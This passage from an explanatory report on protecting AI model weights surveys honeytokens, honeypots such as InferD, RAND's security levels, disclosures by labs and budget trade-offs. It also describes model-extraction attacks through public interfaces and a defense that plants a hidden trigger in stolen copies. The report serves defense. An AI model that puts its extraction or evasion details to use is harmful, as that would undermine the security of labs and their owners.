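A lab can also imitate the server that runs a model. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) built a honeypot that imitates 14 services, including popular programs for running AI models and the public interfaces of commercial models. The honeypot contains no model, and all its replies come from a prepared collection. A firewall rule stops it from starting connections to other computers, so an intruder cannot use it to attack them.

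The researchers left the honeypot open to the internet for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first visitors arrived within hours, and it recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Most visitors were only looking around, as 71% of the addresses sent a single request and 64% of all requests were for either the front page or a list of models. Many of the addresses belonged to known scanning services.

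The visitors who named a model mostly asked for free ones, such as versions of Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, often small enough to run on a home computer. Hammouchi and Lenzini infer that they were looking for cheap computing power. The bait probably influenced this result, because the service that received those requests normally runs small public models.

The most serious activity came from three addresses, which sent 601 requests carrying a credential-stealing program. On a real server with the weakness that the honeypot imitated, the program would have searched for passwords and keys to AI and cloud services. It would then have returned them in a normal-looking reply, so a defender watching only for new outgoing connections would have missed the theft. The honeypot stored the program without running it.

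Nobody used the credentials the researchers planted. This is weak evidence about whether such credentials work, because the researchers had not spread them where thieves collect leaked keys. Hammouchi and Lenzini present the eight weeks as a test of the system, not a measurement of the threat. Their data comes from a publicly accessible address, so it can't show what a skilled intruder inside an AI lab would do. A fake server on a lab's internal network would have far fewer visitors, and each would deserve attention.

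A skilled visitor could expose this honeypot with a simple arithmetic question, because it cannot work out an answer. It also replies within milliseconds, while a real model usually needs seconds. With 50 prepared answers to choose from at random, it has about a 62% chance of repeating one, with small variations, within ten questions.

Putting a small real model behind the honeypot would solve some of these problems. Hammouchi and Lenzini decided against it because a real model costs more to run, gives less predictable replies and could itself be manipulated. The lack of a real model matters less for an internal decoy, which can raise an alarm when an intruder first connects, before they have asked it anything.

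### Has any lab used decoy weights?

No AI lab appears to have disclosed using decoy weights. The controls for deployed weights in RAND's guide cover access, secure storage and encryption, but not decoys or canaries.

This silence is weak evidence that labs don't use decoys, because a lab may prefer not to advertise them, as most organizations in the British trials did. But it leaves no public record of a decoy model exposing a theft, or of how often staff trigger one by mistake. A lab could publish its number of false alarms without revealing where its decoys are.

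### Traps for people who copy a model through its public interface

Some people copy a model without accessing its weights, by sending many questions through its public interface and training their own model on the answers. This is called *model extraction*. The copy is usually imperfect, and they never open a file that could trigger an alarm. Some defenses against model extraction are also called honeypots, but they address a different problem from weight theft.

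*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a system that tries to make the copier waste questions. It gives each user a suspicion score, based partly on the wording and number of their questions. It then adds hints to suspicious users' answers that point to real but useless topics, such as the ancient theory that four bodily fluids control health. A copying program that looks for new topics in each answer follows these hints and uses up its limited number of questions on them. In tests on medicine, finance and law, this reduced the copy's agreement with the original by 6.2% on average, without making answers less accurate for ordinary users. A copier can delay the defense by spreading questions over many separate sessions.

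*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the last layer of an image classifier with one whose answers stay accurate but plant a hidden weakness in any copy trained on them. In 57% to 92% of attempts, adding a particular pattern to an image made the copies give an answer chosen by the owner. The owner can use this to disrupt a copy or to show where it came from. As with watermarks, the owner first has to find the copy and be able to send it images.

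## Should an AI lab invest in these defenses before its basic controls are sound?

A lab should spend most of its money on basic controls first, but it can start on some of these defenses before those controls are finished. Honeytokens cost little and can be added as soon as someone is able to answer their alarms, and short-lived credentials are part of good access control. Routine rebuilding, honeypot networks and diversity can usually wait.

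Basic controls here mean patching, multifactor login, least privilege (giving each account only the access it needs), an inventory of machines and software, network separation and logging.

### How intruders get in

The shares in this table come from Kutscher and cover Mandiant's 2025 investigations in which the attackers' way in was known. The last two columns contain general reasoning about which basic control would help and where it would fall short.

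| Way in | Share | Basic control that helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% | Patching | No patch exists yet |
| Voice phishing | 11% | Identity checks at the help desk | The caller persuades an employee to approve a malicious app |
| Access gained by another intruder | 10% | Quick response to minor alerts | The handover takes seconds |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | Multifactor login | The thief has a token from a completed login |
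| Insiders | 6% | Least privilege and logging | The insider's job requires the access |
| A supplier or partner | 5% | Limits on the supplier's access | The supplier needs broad access to do its work |

The other 27% includes email phishing and malicious websites. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 breaches, shows a similar pattern. Exploits were the first step in 31% of breaches, and credential abuse was the first step in 13%. Passwork, a password-software company, notes that credential abuse appears at some stage in 39% of Verizon's cases.

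These figures mostly describe criminals. Only 15% of the outside attackers in Verizon's data had links to a state, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). But state groups also exploit flaws that already have patches. At least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a business software platform, before SAP released a patch in April 2025. Kutscher reports that six more exploited it afterward, including several suspected Chinese espionage groups. Prompt patching would have closed this route to the six later groups, but not to the first four.

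Few organizations patch promptly. Verizon found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 to 43 days.

### Do the arguments for basics first hold up?

**State intruders use ordinary weaknesses.** The SAP case supports this. A lab that neglects patching therefore leaves them an easy way in. Patching can't stop an intruder who exploits an unknown flaw, but other basic controls still might. If the flaw is in a public web server that the network separates from the model weights, the intruder still needs another way to reach them.

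Insiders are a harder problem because least privilege stops employees who have no access to the weights, but not those whose jobs require it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), describes insiders as one of the biggest remaining risks once a lab has the fundamentals in place.

**Decoys need people to respond to their alarms.** This only requires someone to be on call, which a lab needs anyway. A fake key raises the same alarm whether the intruder got in with an unknown flaw or a stolen password. Decoys work less well against insiders who know where they are, so Nevo and colleagues advise keeping their locations from most employees.

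Logging also matters, though a lab can start with little of it. If an outside service hosts the honeytoken, that service can send the alarm directly. The lab then needs its own logs to find out where the intruder got the token and what else they accessed.

**Diversity gives the lab more to patch.** Suppose a brand of firewall has ten urgent flaws a year and the lab takes 43 days to patch each one. The delays add up to 430 days of exposure, and adding a second brand with as many flaws would raise the total to 860. If the lab patched each flaw within three days, the total for both brands would be at most 60. A lab that patches slowly should therefore speed up its patching before it buys a second product.

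Placing two firewalls of different brands one behind the other helps against an intruder who exploits an unknown flaw in one of them, but not against an administrator who controls both.

**The Defense Department left these techniques out of CMMC Level 3.** As explained earlier, this is only weak evidence that they are ineffective. The department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Model Overview* (2024) does include some closely related requirements. Level 2 contractors must end user sessions automatically under set conditions, which is a mild form of non-persistence. Level 3 contractors must keep a trusted source of approved components, which they would also need to rebuild machines.

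The Department's rules also address a different problem, protecting sensitive documents spread across many contractors and subcontractors, but a lab can keep its weights in a few places and surround them with decoys. The Department's selection is therefore weak evidence of how well a lab's decoys would work against an insider or an intruder exploiting an unknown flaw.

### The case against waiting

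A lab that waits until its basic controls are all in order will never deploy a decoy, because no organization finishes that work. In Verizon's data, the median organization had 50% more critical flaws to patch than the year before. Outside suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions in their cloud accounts.

Honeytokens also cost so little that they can be worth planting even if they stop few intrusions. Suppose an engineer who costs $6,000 a week spends one week planting 30 of them and another week during the year checking false alarms, for a total of $12,000. Suppose also that faster patching costs $150,000 and prevents 8% of intrusions. Half of Mandiant's exploit cases might involve flaws with patches, and the 8% assumes that faster patching stops half of those. The honeytokens would match faster patching per dollar if they stopped 0.64%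 of intrusions, or about one in 156.

This is a reason to deploy some honeytokens early, but not to add more of them in place of patching. A second batch of 30 would add much less than the first, and even the first is useless if nobody responds to the alerts.

AI is also shortening the time defenders have to install a patch. Verizon found that attackers who once took months to exploit a flaw now sometimes take hours, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). In June 2026, CISA cut the deadline for patching the highest-risk flaws to three days, according to Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). Three days is much shorter than the median patching time of 43 days that Verizon reported, but still too long if attackers have an exploit within hours.

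Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploits more on slow patching than on AI, though they expect AI to make the problem worse, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Their data ends in October 2025, before the release of the models that compromised Zero Energy.

Faster exploitation makes patching more urgent, but it also means more intruders will get in before a patch is ready. Once they are in, only defenses inside the network, such as decoys and network separation, can help. Decoys may still work when the intruder is an AI agent. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, compared 21 AI models with 47 human red teamers and concluded that deception works on both, but for different reasons.

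The case against waiting fails if a lab treats decoys as a substitute for basic controls. Nevo and colleagues stress that spending more on defending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. Their example is a forgotten copy of the weights that is less well protected than the others. A thief who finds that copy may be able to steal the weights without encountering a decoy.

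### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 31 experts and described five levels of protection for model weights. Each includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Intruders it should stop | Security staff | Deception | Non-persistence | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic ability to respond | None | None | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Someone qualified on call at all hours | None | None | Not specified |
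| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 24 people or 5% of employees, whichever is more | Honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights | Access permissions expire unless renewed | Two |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | About 100 people | High-quality, closely monitored honeypots | As SL3 | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | As SL4 | As SL4 | As SL3 | Eight |

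The basic controls in this section correspond roughly to SL1 and SL2. At SL2, a lab must install security updates on production systems within 21 days, about half the median time Verizon reported. SL3 shortens this to seven days for critical updates. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5.

Decoys first appear at SL3, with a warning that many experts consider honeypots ineffective. The red-team experiments described earlier give some reason to disagree, at least for intruders who explore the network. But Nevo and colleagues do not include honeypots among the measures they call urgent, which include keeping all copies of the weights in a few monitored places and reducing the number of people who can access them.

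At SL3, a lab also regularly compares its software with a protected clean copy. This finds changes but, unlike a routine rebuild, does not remove them. Each of the layers must keep the weights safe even if all the others fail. This requires a kind of diversity, since two layers that depend on the same login system would count as one.

Nevo and colleagues generally advise a lab to make one level work well before investing in the next, except for measures that take years, such as isolated networks and special hardware, which a lab in a hurry should start early. Honeytokens take only days to plant, so they don't fall under this exception, and a strict reading would put them after SL2. But Nevo and colleagues give this advice because cost and effort rise steeply from one level to the next, which hardly applies to a fake key that takes an hour to set up.

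### Later guidance

RAND's 2026 report on protecting training methods puts temporary administrator privileges at its third level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe a form of non-persistence for data at that level, in which the lab's systems assemble the sensitive parts of a method only when a job needs them, then delete the result or restrict access to it. This gives an intruder less time to find a complete copy. RAND's separate guide to the AI lifecycle lists no decoys among its controls for deployed weights.

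Work on the highest security level has continued since 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to write a standard for it, with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI labs. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

*Security Architecture*, apparently a draft of that standard, includes a clear example of diversity. Traffic between two sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Using a second supplier for one critical connection costs far less than varying every computer. The design also physically limits how fast data can leave the area where the lab keeps its weights.

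### What have the labs disclosed?

Anthropic has been the most explicit about including deception in its plans. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy lists honeypots among the monitoring measures for its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to protect the weights of more dangerous models. In June 2024, OpenAI described a form of non-persistence in which employees' permission to access stored research weights expires after a set time. Employees need approval from more than one person to get that permission.

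Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, uses RAND's security levels to recommend how much protection is needed. These recommendations set a goal but don't commit the company to any particular decoy or rebuild schedule.

Other statements concern ordinary access limits. In October 2023, OpenAI said that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Outsiders could use its most capable models only through an interface that kept the weights under OpenAI's control.

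These statements describe plans and methods, not results.

### Comparing the five defenses

The costs and times in this table are rough estimates for a lab with 200 employees. The costs include staff time at $6,000 a week, plus $60,000 of products for the honeypot network and $80,000 for diversity.

| Defense | First-year cost | Staff time | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeytokens | $12,000 | 2 weeks | Days |
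| Short-lived credentials | $120,000 | 20 weeks | 3 to 6 months |
| Routine rebuilding | $150,000 | 25 weeks | 3 to 9 months |
| Honeypot network | $120,000 | 10 weeks | 1 to 3 months |
| Diversity in a few critical systems | $200,000 | 20 weeks | 6 to 12 months |

The next table compares the evidence from earlier sections and the intruders each defense affects.

| Defense | Evidence | Works best against | Misses |
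|---|---|---|---|
| Honeytokens | Thin for skilled humans | Someone searching for keys or files | Someone who already knows where the weights are |
| Short-lived credentials | Incidents show the harm done by old keys, but few measurements exist | Someone using a copied credential later | Someone who controls a live account or device |
| Routine rebuilding | Speed tests and incident reports | Someone with a hidden foothold on a server | Someone on a firewall, or with a valid login |
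| Honeypot network | Controlled experiments lasting about a day | Someone who scans or explores | Someone who goes straight to the target |
| Diversity | Counts of shared flaws | Someone trying to stop a service | Someone who can steal the weights from any one system |

Honeypot networks have the best experimental evidence but are not the best first purchase. The main experiment used one decoy for every real machine, and a small lab would probably install far fewer. According to ITPro, the UK's NCSC also warns that deception tools may produce noise rather than insight without a clear strategy. A few honeytokens are easier to maintain than a honeypot network.

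Short-lived credentials are the closest of the five to a basic control. A lab that is reviewing who can reach its weights can make the remaining permissions temporary at the same time. This also limits what a former employee or a bribed contractor can do with an old login. Diversity comes last for a lab that mainly fears theft, but it would rank higher for a lab more worried about an attack that shuts down its service.

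### A small lab with $600,000

Suppose the 200-person lab has six security staff and, after daily work, $600,000 for new projects this year, including the value of staff time. The lab patches slowly, and faster patching would cost $150,000. Central logging with someone on call would cost $180,000. Giving staff hardware login keys and removing unnecessary access to the weights would cost $150,000.

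The best order depends on what the lab already has.

| Starting point | Order of spending | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Poor logging, poor access control | Logging, honeytokens, access control, patching, then short-lived credentials for administrators only ($108,000) | $0 |
| Good logging, poor access control | Honeytokens, access control together with short-lived credentials, patching, routine rebuilding | $18,000 |
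| Poor logging, good access control | Logging, honeytokens, patching, short-lived credentials, then rebuilding of the most exposed servers ($138,000) | $0 |
| Good logging, good access control | Honeytokens, patching, short-lived credentials, routine rebuilding, honeypot network | $48,000 |

In the first case, logging comes before access control because the lab can't tell which permissions are unnecessary until it knows who uses them. Honeytokens come immediately afterward, because someone is now available to respond to an alarm. In the second case, the lab can plant honeytokens in the first week. It can then replace permanent permissions directly with temporary ones, which avoids doing the work twice.

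Only the lab with both good logging and good access control can afford a honeypot network. It could put the remaining $48,000 toward an outside red team to test whether staff notice when someone touches a decoy. None of the four labs spends money on diversity.

The order also depends on the intruder. If the lab has reason to think someone is already inside, it should investigate, then rebuild the affected machines and replace their credentials before starting anything else. If it is more worried about its own employees, it should fix any weak access controls before patching. A lab that fears intruders who exploit unknown flaws has more reason to separate the servers that hold the weights from everything that faces the internet.

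Even the best-prepared of these labs would still be well short of SL3 after spending the whole budget. Nevo and colleagues call for at least 24 security staff for SL3, four times as many as this lab employs.
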